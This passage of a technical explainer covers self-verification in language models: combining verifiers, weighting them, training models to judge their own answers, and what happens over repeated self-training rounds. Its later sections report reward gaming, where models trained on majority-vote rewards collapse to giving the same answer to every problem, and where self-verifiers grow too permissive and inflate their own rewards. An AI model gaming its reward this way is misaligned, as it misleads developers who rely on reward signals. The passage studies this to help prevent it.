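Reasoning takes much more computation than a label score. The school mathematics test required 168,960 verdicts per model, so justifications of up to 50 words could add over eight million words. Untrained reasoning verifiers also fail in new ways. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that changing a few words of the instruction could move a verifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 3 to 4 points. Some verifiers also gave invalid verdicts, ran out of tokens or repeated themselves endlessly.

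### Requiring several verifiers to agree

If one filter is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to keep only the answers that pass two. Suppose the filters make their errors independently, both among correct answers and among wrong ones. The odds of a correct answer are then multiplied by both acceptance ratios:

odds after = odds before × (t₁ / φ₁) × (t₂ / φ₂)

Two useful filters reinforce each other because both ratios exceed one. If one filter is harmful, its ratio is below one, and the other filter has to be strong enough to cancel its effect.

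Song and colleagues tested such combinations on school mathematics. They call the results relative gaps, but the values match the ordinary gaps in percentage points. "Label" is the top-20% cutoff, "Binary" is the reasoned accept/reject verdict, and "Score" is the reasoned score with a cutoff of 8 out of 10.

| Model | Label | Binary | Score | Label + binary | Binary + score | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
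| Qwen-1.5 7B | +7.46 | +3.98 | +1.84 | +9.02 | +4.88 | +9.12 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | −6.09 | +1.79 | +1.69 | −5.73 | +2.45 | −5.60 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | −2.30 | +3.07 | +1.84 | −1.87 | +3.62 | −2.00 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | +5.04 | +0.86 | +2.78 | +5.08 | +3.15 | +7.61 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | +4.34 | +3.50 | +2.09 | +4.47 | +3.27 | +2.96 |

Adding the binary verdict to the label filter raised the gap for 18 of the 21 models, and the average increase across all 21 was 0.4 points. None of the three negative label gaps became positive when the label filter was combined with the binary verdict, the score, or both. Using more filters could also produce a smaller gap than using fewer, as it did for Llama-3.1 8B.

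The formula gives a rough idea of why the 14B model stayed negative. If we treat the whole benchmark as a single question, the model's label filter multiplied the odds by about 0.77 and its binary verdict multiplied them by 1.08. Together they should give a gap of about −4.2 points, but the measured gap was −5.73. The second filter would have needed a gap of about +5.7 points by itself to cancel the label filter. For the two reasoned filters, the same calculation predicts +3.4 points, but the measured gap was +2.45. Both combinations did worse than independent filters would. This would be expected if verdicts from the same model share errors, although treating 1,320 questions as one could also cause a discrepancy.

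Requiring agreement also leaves fewer answers. If the label cutoff keeps 26 of 128 answers and half of those also pass the reasoned verdict, 13 remain, and some questions may have none left.

### Weighting verifiers by their accuracy

One can give better verifiers more weight instead of giving every verifier a veto. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) weights 33 judges and reward models (models trained to score responses) in this way. The paper defines the "generation-verification gap" as the difference between the accuracy of the selected answers and the best possible accuracy, so a smaller gap is better under this definition.

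Their method, Weaver, estimates each verifier's error rates mostly from how often the verifiers agree. Let π be the share of correct answers. If errors are independent given correctness, verifiers i and j both accept an answer with probability

P(both accept) = π · tᵢ · tⱼ + (1 − π) · φᵢ · φⱼ

The method fits the rates to equations like this one for every pair, using a small labelled sample to estimate π. If verifier i accepts an answer, this adds log(tᵢ / φᵢ) to the log-odds that the answer is correct, and if it rejects the answer, this adds log((1 − tᵢ) / (1 − φᵢ)). When a verifier's estimated t is below its φ, its acceptance therefore lowers the log-odds. In practice, Weaver also discards verifiers that seem too weak.

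With 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, an unweighted average of ten highly ranked reward models did worse than taking the first answer on two of four benchmarks. On MATH500, accuracy was 78.0% for the first answer, 75.4% for the unweighted average and 93.4% for Weaver. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the figures were 42.9%, 41.3% and 72.1%. An existing self-verification method stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the first answer's accuracy on all four benchmarks.

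Much of this improvement may depend on having many separately trained verifiers. The independence assumption would be less plausible for several prompts given to one model, because the model may accept the same popular wrong answer each time, and that agreement would inflate the method's accuracy estimates. The method also takes a lot of compute, since each answer needs more than 30 verdicts. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reduced the compute by training a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined score, and this model kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy.

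### Using labelled answers to set the direction

To tune the direction and strength of the weights on labelled answers, as Song and colleagues suggest, an experimenter can give an answer with score s the weight

w = exp(α · s)

A positive α favours high scores, a negative α favours low scores, and α = 0 leaves the distribution unchanged. For small α, the gap on a question is approximately α · Cov(s, u), so reversing the sign of α reverses the sign of the gap. Verifier C from the egg example rated most wrong answers above most correct ones. The table shows how different values of α change the 40% starting accuracy.

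| α | Accuracy after weighting | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | −13 |
| 0 | 40% | 0 |
| −5 | 58% | +18 |
| −10 | 73% | +33 |

To choose α, the experimenter samples several answers to each labelled question, computes the weighted accuracy for each candidate value, and averages over the questions. The experimenter then needs to test the value with the highest average on other labelled questions, because choosing the best of many values exaggerates its benefit.

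Detecting a negative gap may not take many labels. With the 20-point spread between questions assumed earlier, a gap of −5.6 points would be two standard errors below zero with about 50 questions, and a gap of −2 points would need about 400. Each question needs only one reference answer, which can be used to mark all 128 samples. Learning many weights is harder. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted weighted combinations of their verifiers with labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy was 20.1% lower on average than with all the labels.

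Assuming that a model's gap has the same sign as a related model's would be risky. Song and colleagues suggest finding the best cutoff on a small model and then using it on a large one, but the label gaps of Qwen-1.5 7B and 14B had opposite signs.

A single α can't repair every faulty score either. In the earlier example with three score bands, reversing the sign would favour the low band, where most answers were wrong. Using labels to select only the middle band would instead raise accuracy from 50% to 80%, compared with 73% for the high and middle bands together. Qwen-1.5 14B may need this kind of correction, since stricter cutoffs gave it worse results. Song and colleagues proposed sign tuning but didn't test it, so it is unknown whether it would have helped this model.

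### Training a model to judge its own answers

Labels can also be used to train the verifier. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts. At each step, the model solved a batch of mathematics problems, and a program marked the solutions against reference answers. The researchers removed malformed solutions and questions with no correct solution, then chose equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from a variety of questions. The model judged these solutions, and a verdict counted as correct if it matched the program's.

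Balancing the batch removes the incentive to accept every answer, since that strategy would be right only half the time. But the batch is balanced across questions rather than within each one, so a model could still earn reward by accepting answers to easy questions and rejecting answers to hard ones, which would not improve the gap.

To test the trained verifiers on another model's work, Chen and colleagues had them judge solutions from a distilled DeepSeek model. The table compares the original models with versions trained only to solve problems and versions trained only to verify.

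| Model | Original | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve therefore improved verifiers unreliably, though for the 7B model it did almost as well. These results are verdict accuracies, so they don't give the gap.

A closer test used the 1.5B model's verdicts on its own answers. The researchers sampled several answers, combined a majority vote with the verdicts, and compared the result with the vote alone. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

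| Version of the 1.5B model | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.2 | −0.1 | −3.6 |
| Trained to solve | −1.2 | +0.2 | −2.2 |
| Trained to verify | +1.2 | +1.4 | 0.0 |

Only the version trained to verify did at least as well as the majority vote on all three benchmarks. The gains are small, though, and the 1.2 points on MATH500 amount to six problems. The majority vote is also a harder baseline than the average accuracy used to define the gap, so a method could fail to beat the vote and still have a positive gap.

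This approach needs reference answers and extra computation, and Chen and colleagues tried it only on mathematics with models of up to 7 billion parameters. *FABSVer* (2026) describes existing methods that also use known answers to reward verdicts, typically training solving and self-verification together.

### Learning from a verifier that has seen the solution

A right or wrong label doesn't show a verifier where a solution goes wrong. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) provided that information by giving the reference solution to one copy of the model, the teacher, which can compare it with the attempt. The other copy, the student, sees only the problem and the attempt, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for its verdict and written feedback. A second reward encourages correct verdicts. After training, the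 verifier no longer needs the reference solution.

They used Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems that it originally solved less than 20% of the time. The generator wrote a solution, the verifier accepted it or explained what was wrong, and the generator revised it, for up to 20 rounds. On problems the generator had sometimes solved, final accuracy was 20.6% with the untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On science questions, the difference was much larger:

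| Verification | Questions never solved before | Questions sometimes solved before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |

Two simpler kinds of training did much worse on mathematics. Training the student on text the teacher had written gave no gain, and rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only slightly. Wu and Raghunathan attribute the first failure to the student learning from the teacher's sentences but having to continue its own at test time. In the successful method, the student writes the feedback and the teacher supplies probabilities for what comes next.

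Most of these gains do not count as a generation-verification gap, because the generator writes new solutions after reading the feedback. When the researchers replaced the verdicts with perfectly accurate ones, the trained verifier's feedback still raised accuracy by 3.2 points more than the untrained verifier's, so some of the benefit comes from better advice.

Another comparison comes closer to measuring the gap. The verifier chose a solution it had accepted from several independent attempts, or a random attempt if it had accepted none. The trained verifier did better than the untrained one with all three generators tested. At the same acceptance rate, its accepted solutions were also 3 to 5 times as likely to be correct as the untrained verifier's, although that figure pools problems of different difficulty.

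Both training methods depend on information from outside the model. One uses reference answers, and the other uses both reference answers and full reference solutions. Training without such information can make a verifier worse. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) used the model being trained as its own verifier and found that it became too permissive, which inflated its rewards unless they added explicit stabilization.

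### Letting the verifier weight the votes

A majority vote ignores the verifier, while choosing the single highest-scoring answer ignores how often the generator reached it. Weighted voting uses both by adding up the verifier's scores for all the solutions that end in the same answer. If a share p_c of the solutions are correct, with average score s_c, and a share p_a end in wrong answer a, with average score s_a, then with many samples the correct answer beats a when

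p_c · s_c > p_a · s_a

Suppose 40% of solutions are correct and 45% share one wrong answer. The correct answer loses a plain vote, but wins the weighted one if its average score is more than 1.125 times as high as the wrong answer's. Weighting can also make a correct answer lose. If 45% of solutions are correct with an average score of 0.5, and 40% share a wrong answer with an average score of 0.6, the wrong answer wins. In a weighted vote, the verifier can be wrong about many solutions and still help, as long as it doesn't favour a popular wrong answer by too much.

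*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the verifier while the solutions are being written. The method proposes one reasoning step at a time. A verifier V estimates whether the step is correct, and a second model Q estimates whether the solution so far will lead to a correct answer. The method accepts the step with probability (V · Q)^α and otherwise tries another, up to a total of five. If it rejects all five, it picks one at random, favoring higher scores. It writes five full solutions this way and takes a majority vote. Like the weights in the definition of the gap, the scores change how likely each solution is, but a low-scoring step can still be accepted.

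The table gives accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on three of the five benchmarks. The last two have multiple-choice questions, but the verifier scores reasoning steps numerically.

| Method | MATH | Science questions | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 70.6% | 56.0% | 44.2% |
| Majority vote, 5 solutions | 75.2% | 59.0% | 54.6% |
| Weighted vote, 5 solutions | 78.0% | 61.5% | 51.4% |
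| Weighted vote, 25 solutions | 80.5% | 67.0% | 56.2% |
| Search for the best-scoring steps | 77.4% | 44.8% | 38.0% |
| Verifier-guided, α = 10 | 81.1% | 70.3% | 64.5% |

The search kept only the solutions whose steps had the highest scores from V, and it did worse than a single unfiltered solution on the science questions and logic puzzles. The same verifier improved accuracy on both when it guided the sampling more gently, with the help of Q. The verifier was trained on mathematics, where even the strict search helped. Weighting five votes lowered accuracy on the logic puzzles by 3.2 points, but this is weak evidence of harm because there were only 100 puzzles and results varied between runs.

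Fadeeva and colleagues also added random noise to the verifier's scores, and their method remained comparatively stable. Random noise tends to average out over several solutions, but a shared error raises the score of the same wrong answer every time, so this result is only weak evidence about shared errors. Both V and Q came from a separately trained 7-billion-parameter model, much larger than the generator, so the experiment also didn't test self-verification. At α = 10, the method used an estimated 6.5 times as much computation as a plain vote over 25 solutions.

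### Matching the change to the cause

The right change depends on why the gap is zero or negative.

| Cause | Change that addresses it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| An option prior moves all scores across a fixed cutoff | A quantile cutoff, or correcting the prior | The ranking may also be poor |
| The verdict needs more steps than one token allows | Written reasoning | The prompts in the main comparison also differed |
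| High scores favour wrong answers | Labelled examples to reverse or reshape the weights | Untested on the models with negative gaps |
| Generator and verifier share errors | A verifier from another family, or training with reference solutions | No direct comparison of the two |
| The batch contains no correct answer | A better generator, or revision after feedback | No filter can help |

None of these studies compared all the main changes on one model with a known negative gap. The two studies that trained self-verifiers used different models, problems and measures, and neither reported results for a one-token label score. Song and colleagues tested reasoned verdicts, tournaments and combined filters on Qwen-1.5 14B, but not sign tuning or a verifier trained to judge.

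## What happens when a model trains on answers chosen this way?

When a model trains on answers that passed its own verification, any wrong answers among them become more likely in the next batch, which the updated model also verifies. A positive gap usually makes one round of training worthwhile, but it is a poor predictor of the effect of several rounds.

### One round of the loop

In the version Song and colleagues used, the current model writes and scores many answers to each training question, and a program keeps those that pass the cutoff. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights to make the kept answers more probable. The fine-tuned model is both generator and verifier in the next round.

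Ideally, the new model f_{t+1} would produce answers exactly as often as they occur in the filtered distribution f_t[w]. In practice it only comes close. Let ε be the largest difference between the accuracy of the new model and the accuracy of the filtered answers. Since the filtered answers have accuracy J(f_t) + gap,

J(f_{t+1}) − J(f_t) ≥ gap − ε

With a gap of 5 points and an ε of 2, accuracy rises by at least 3 points. A zero or negative gap removes this guarantee, but accuracy doesn't have to fall, because the bound is only a lower limit on the change.

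The same definition of ε also gives an upper limit on the change in accuracy, gap + ε. For Qwen-1.5 14B, the label gap is −5.6 points. If ε were 2 points, training on the kept answers would lower accuracy by between 3.6 and 7.6 points. If ε were 8, the change could range from a loss of 13.6 points to a gain of 2.4. A negative gap therefore guarantees a drop in accuracy only if the new model imitates the kept answers closely enough that ε is smaller than the size of the gap.

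Qwen-1.5 7B is the only model for which Song and colleagues report training on label-filtered answers. Its label gap was positive, so their study doesn't show how this training affects a model with a negative gap. The closest evidence is the programming experiment by Rad and colleagues, in which accuracy fell once the corrupted rewards favoured wrong answers.

### Gains that do not come from the gap

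A model can score higher after training without getting better at the task. Suppose 60% of its solutions reach the right number, but a tenth of those leave out the closing phrase that the benchmark requires. Its measured accuracy is then 54%. If a filter ignores correctness, the answers it keeps are also 54% accurate, so the generation-verification gap is zero. If fine-tuning on those answers then teaches the model to write the phrase every time, its measured accuracy rises to 60%.

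Qwen-1.5 7B and 14B gained some of their accuracy by learning the required answer format. Song and colleagues marked the solutions twice, once requiring the exact format and once accepting the right number anywhere. The two results differed before training and agreed after the first round.

An unfiltered baseline is another way to detect such gains. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one randomly chosen solution to each school mathematics problem. A random choice has an expected gap of zero, yet accuracy rose from 80.5% to 82.1% after one round. The rise could be noise, since repeated evaluations of the same model differed by one or two points. After five rounds, accuracy had fallen to 73.2%.

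### Why the gap shrinks

Song and colleagues repeated the loop with Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. With the binary reasoned verdict, the gap on school mathematics fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. On the harder MATH problems, this took up to four rounds. With label verification, the 7B model's gap fell from about 7 points to nearly zero after one round. Other label cutoffs gave the same result.

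A small gap at this stage means that further rounds will add little, but the model keeps the accuracy it has gained.

Label verification may reduce the gap to zero faster because it pushes accuracy on individual questions towards 0% or 100%. Suppose a verifier accepts correct answers at twice the rate of wrong ones. On questions with 50% accuracy, it raises accuracy to 66.7%, a gap of 16.7 points. If training leaves half the questions at 95% and the other half at 5%, the same verifier raises these to 97.4% and 9.5%, and the average gap is only 3.5 points. The gap shrinks because fewer batches contain both correct and wrong answers, even though the verifier is as good as before. The verifier may also have become worse at judging the errors that remain, and the published gaps aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

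*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports diminishing returns when a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trains on more of its own verified answers. Beyond a moderate amount, repetition and verifier errors outweigh the benefit of more data.

### Losing the rare correct answers

Average accuracy can rise while a model loses the ability to solve some questions at all. Pass@k measures this loss. It is the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a question 2% of the time, 64 attempts will include a correct one with probability

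1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%

If training lowers the success rate to 0.5%, this falls to 27%, although the model's accuracy on the question has dropped by only 1.5 points.

Song and colleagues found that repeated rounds of training raised Qwen-1.5 7B's pass@k for small k and lowered it for large k. They suspected that the model was settling on wrong answers that its verifier accepted, and tested this by changing the verifier. Pass@k did not decline when they filtered answers with true labels, but it did when they used the much larger Qwen-1.5 72B. A stronger verifier therefore didn't prevent the decline while it still accepted some wrong answers.

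Even with true labels, a model can still lose rare solutions. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write small programs that transform text, such as one that shortens a name to initials. An exact outside checker ran every program, so no wrong one entered the training data. The table shows results after two rounds.

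| Tasks | Pass@8 before | Pass@8 after | Pass@64 before | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 46.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | 38.0% | 46.0% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

Pass@64, the share of tasks with a correct program among 64 attempts, fell below the original model's level in all four training runs. Even training on correct solutions made the model's attempts more alike. Strozzi tested only one model and one small programming language, but the result shows that accepted errors are only one cause of lost diversity.

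### How accepted errors spread

If each new model imitates the kept answers perfectly and the verifier doesn't change, every round multiplies each answer's share by that answer's acceptance rate, so small differences between the rates compound.

The correct answer to the egg problem is 31. Suppose the verifier accepts 31 in 80% of cases, 41 in 90% and 36 in 10%. The table shows what happens to the three answers over repeated training.

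| Rounds completed | 31 (correct) | 41 | 36 | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 62% |
| 1 | 52% | 44% | 5% | 81% |
| 2 | 51% | 48% | 1% | 84% |
| 3 | 48% | 52% | 0% | 85% |
| 10 | 29% | 71% | 0% | 87% |

The first round raises accuracy by 12 points because it removes most of the 36s. After that, nearly all the remaining errors are 41s, which the verifier accepts more often than the correct answer. Its false positive rate on this question has risen from 50% to 82%, above the true positive rate of 80%, so the gap is now negative. The acceptance rate rises throughout, which a developer without labels could mistake for progress.

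In Rad and colleagues' equations, verifier errors merely slow training as long as the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate. The egg example behaves differently because the equations use one false positive rate for all wrong answers. If the verifier accepts some wrong answers more readily than the correct one, those wrong answers can take over even if the average false positive rate starts below the true positive rate. Rad and colleagues do allow the rates to change during training, but then their condition gives only the current direction of training.

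### Training towards the majority answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model using its own majority vote as the verifier, without asking it to judge solutions in words. The model attempted each problem 32 times, and reinforcement learning rewarded every attempt that matched the most common final answer.

At its best, this training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on competition problems it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, it matched reinforcement learning with true labels. With DAPO, the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with true labels kept improving accuracy. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, because the model had started to end nearly every response with the same answer, whatever the problem.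 Identical answers always agree, so they earn the maximum reward.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which came to answer "1" to almost every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1.

Collapse can also come from questions that are too hard. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model trained on problems from AIME 2025. Its majority answers were almost all wrong from the start, but its attempts came to agree almost completely, and its accuracy fell to zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities become much more common as benchmarks get harder.

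Some training algorithms make weak majorities especially influential. They subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divide by the standard deviation. If a share m of the attempts match the majority answer, each of these receives a weight of

√((1 − m) / m)

Each agreeing attempt has a weight of 0.5 when 80% of the attempts agree and 2 when only 20% do, so it counts for more when the vote is less reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes giving no positive reward unless one answer clearly leads. This would help when wrong answers are scattered, but a popular wrong answer would still be rewarded.

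Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Stopping early, using 1% of the DAPO problems as a labelled test set, kept accuracy close to its peak on the other benchmarks.
- Taking the majority answers from the original model and never updating them made training stable, with similar accuracy. The model could no longer earn reward by changing what the majority said.
- Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse. Choosing them by how strongly the original model's attempts agreed worked without labels.

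### Why wrong labels often do little harm

Training on majority answers can work even when they are often wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to the combined effect of the questions in a batch. All questions update the same weights, and at ordinary batch sizes a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them because the effect of the other questions outweighed that of the wrong label.

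This works only if the errors push the weights in different directions, so that they cancel out across questions. Wilson and colleagues measured the direction in which each reward would move the weights. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the true labels did not change the average direction. Reversing the same share with a rule that penalized the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones distorted it badly. When majority votes set the rewards on mathematics problems, the direction matched that of true labels for all five models. The match isn't perfect over a whole training run, since true labels still led to better majority answers on new problems.

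Results on programming also suggest that random errors are tolerable. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), artificially raising both the false positive and false negative rates from 5% to 30% lowered the best average test score only from 0.892 to 0.869. These figures come from one random seed. They also record each run's peak, so they would not show a later decline.

This limits what the egg table can predict, because the table covers only one question. Other questions could teach the model to stop adding the dropped eggs, even if its verifier prefers 41. For the same reason, two filters with the same gap can have different effects. A label score that is wrong for unrelated reasons on each question may do little harm, but one that favours short or fluent wrong solutions everywhere would push every update in the same direction. Nobody has measured which kind of error the label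 scores of Qwen-1.5 14B have.

### The solver-verifier gap model

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole course of training with two equations. The verifier is again the model itself, which scores several of its own answers, discards the low-scoring ones, and picks the remaining answer to which it gives the highest average log-probability per token.

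They measure ability by uncertainty, which is the negative log-probability of an answer. Let U_s be the average uncertainty of an ordinary answer (the solver) and U_v that of the selected answer (the verifier). The solver-verifier gap is G = U_s − U_v. Both uncertainties fall at a rate that depends on this gap:

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

The constants α and β set how fast the solver and verifier improve, and k and b describe how strongly the gap drives training. If α is larger than β, the solver catches up and the gap shrinks exponentially towards a limit:

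G(t) = G_∞ + (G₀ − G_∞) · exp(−k(α − β)t), where G_∞ = b/k

The solver's total improvement is α / (α − β) times (G₀ − G_∞). If the gap starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.1, and α is twice β, the solver's uncertainty falls by 0.8 and the verifier's by 0.4. A larger initial gap therefore allows more improvement. Researchers can use the first few rounds to estimate where training will level off.

The curves fitted Phi-4-mini's measured uncertainties well across ten rounds. The model's accuracy also rose, from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K and from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH, though these figures are for the problems it trained on.

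However, this model doesn't explain much about a non-positive generation-verification gap. Its gap measures confidence, and a language model's uncertainty also falls when it grows more confident in wrong answers. The selection rule favours answers that are already probable, so G will usually be positive even if the verifier's scores are useless. The equations also describe a smooth approach to a limit, so they can't produce the rise and collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw.

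Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the selected answers with answers from a stronger outside model, DeepSeek-V3. On MATH, this improved on self-training by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, where the self-trained models were already almost as accurate as DeepSeek-V3, the changes were +0.1 and −0.8 points. It made little difference whether the outside answers came early or late.

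### Errors that an outside verifier misses

An outside verifier can have the same problem. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied systems in which a small model answers first and an OpenAI model checks the answer without seeing the solution. When GPT-4o mini was the verifier on GSM8K, its false positive rate, which they call its blind spot, rose from 12% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 55% for the 14-billion-parameter version, probably because the larger model's errors were subtler. If training makes a generator better, a fixed verifier may therefore miss a growing share of its errors.

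The small model then trained on a stronger model's corrections of the rejected answers, whereas the usual loop trains on accepted answers. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% in every round, while the true rate in the answers given to users ranged from 14% to 32%. The small model was getting worse, but no measurement that relied on the verifier showed it. This was a single training run, but the difference between the estimated and true rates is far too large to be sampling noise.

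In this experiment, fine-tuning on the corrections harmed the model by eventually damaging its output format. The experiment doesn't show accepted errors accumulating. Rajput and colleagues studied that process only in a simulated classification task, where the error rate after verification started at 33%. Training on corrections alone reduced it to 25%, while training on both corrections and accepted answers reduced it to 30%. With a perfect verifier, the error rate was zero. Including accepted errors in the training data therefore made training less effective in the simulation, but didn't make the model worse than it was at the start.

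### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Zhang tested a much stricter outside check, which requires the correct final answer, recalculates the arithmetic with a computer-algebra program, and looks for contradictory or impossible quantities. It rejected about a third of the solutions that had reached the right answer. The table shows the same model's accuracy on GSM8K after training on solutions chosen in four ways.

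| Solutions kept | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | 80.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Those with the majority answer | 80.5% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Those with the correct answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Correct answer and sound steps | 80.5% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

Only the majority filter relies on the model's own judgment, and it did almost as well as checking the final answer. That is plausible for a model that starts at 80%, because most of its majority answers will be right. Checking the steps made no difference in the first round but added more than five points by the fifth. The generation-verification gap can't show this advantage, because any filter that keeps only correct answers already has the largest gap possible, whatever reasoning the model learns from those answers.

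Other differences between the filters may have contributed. The random filter kept 7,473 solutions in the first round, the step check 30,983 and the answer check 46,836, so the models also differed in their number of training steps. Solutions were cut off at 1,536 tokens, and one that was cut off would have no final answer. All the filters except the random one would tend to remove such solutions, so part of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the limit. The step check is also fairly lenient, since it allows a fifth of the calculations it can parse to be wrong.

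### A test to run before training

A developer can use a few hundred labelled questions to check whether a verifier is safe to train on. Song and colleagues, Shafayat and colleagues, and Zhang each used parts of the following test.

1. **Label a sample.** Set aside questions with known answers that resemble the training questions, and never train on them. Sample and judge answers with exactly the prompts and settings planned for training. Choose the cutoff on one half of the questions and use the other half for the remaining steps.

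2. **Measure the gap on each question, then average.** Add an interval of two standard errors on each side. With the 20-point spread assumed earlier, 400 questions give an interval of about ±2 points. If the interval includes zero, the filter has not shown that it helps. If it lies entirely below zero, don't train on the kept answers.

3. **Compare the true and false positive rates.** Calculate them within each question that has both right and wrong answers, because pooled rates can mislead. Also check how often the verifier accepts the most common wrong answer. If it accepts that answer more often than the correct one, later rounds may do harm even though the first one helps.

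4. **Swap the labels and shuffle the options.** For label verification, reverse the order in which the prompt mentions "Correct" and "Incorrect", and try another pair of words. For list selection, show the same answers in several orders. If the gap changes by more than its interval, it depends on the wording or order, and the result from a single prompt isn't reliable.

5. **Count the questions with nothing accepted.** These questions disappear from the training data. If there are many, and most are hard, the model will train mainly on what it can already do. A quantile cutoff avoids this but keeps some answers even when all of them are wrong.

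6. **Compare with a random filter.** For each question, keep the same number of answers at random. Train one copy of the model on these and another on the verifier's choices, for one short round. Any improvement that both copies share, such as learning the answer format, did not come from the verifier.

7. **Measure again after every round.** Use new answers from the updated model, since the old rates may no longer apply. Track pass@k at a large k, and look for the same final answer appearing on unrelated questions. Stop when the gap's interval reaches zero or when accuracy on the labelled questions starts to fall, even if the verifier is accepting more answers than before.
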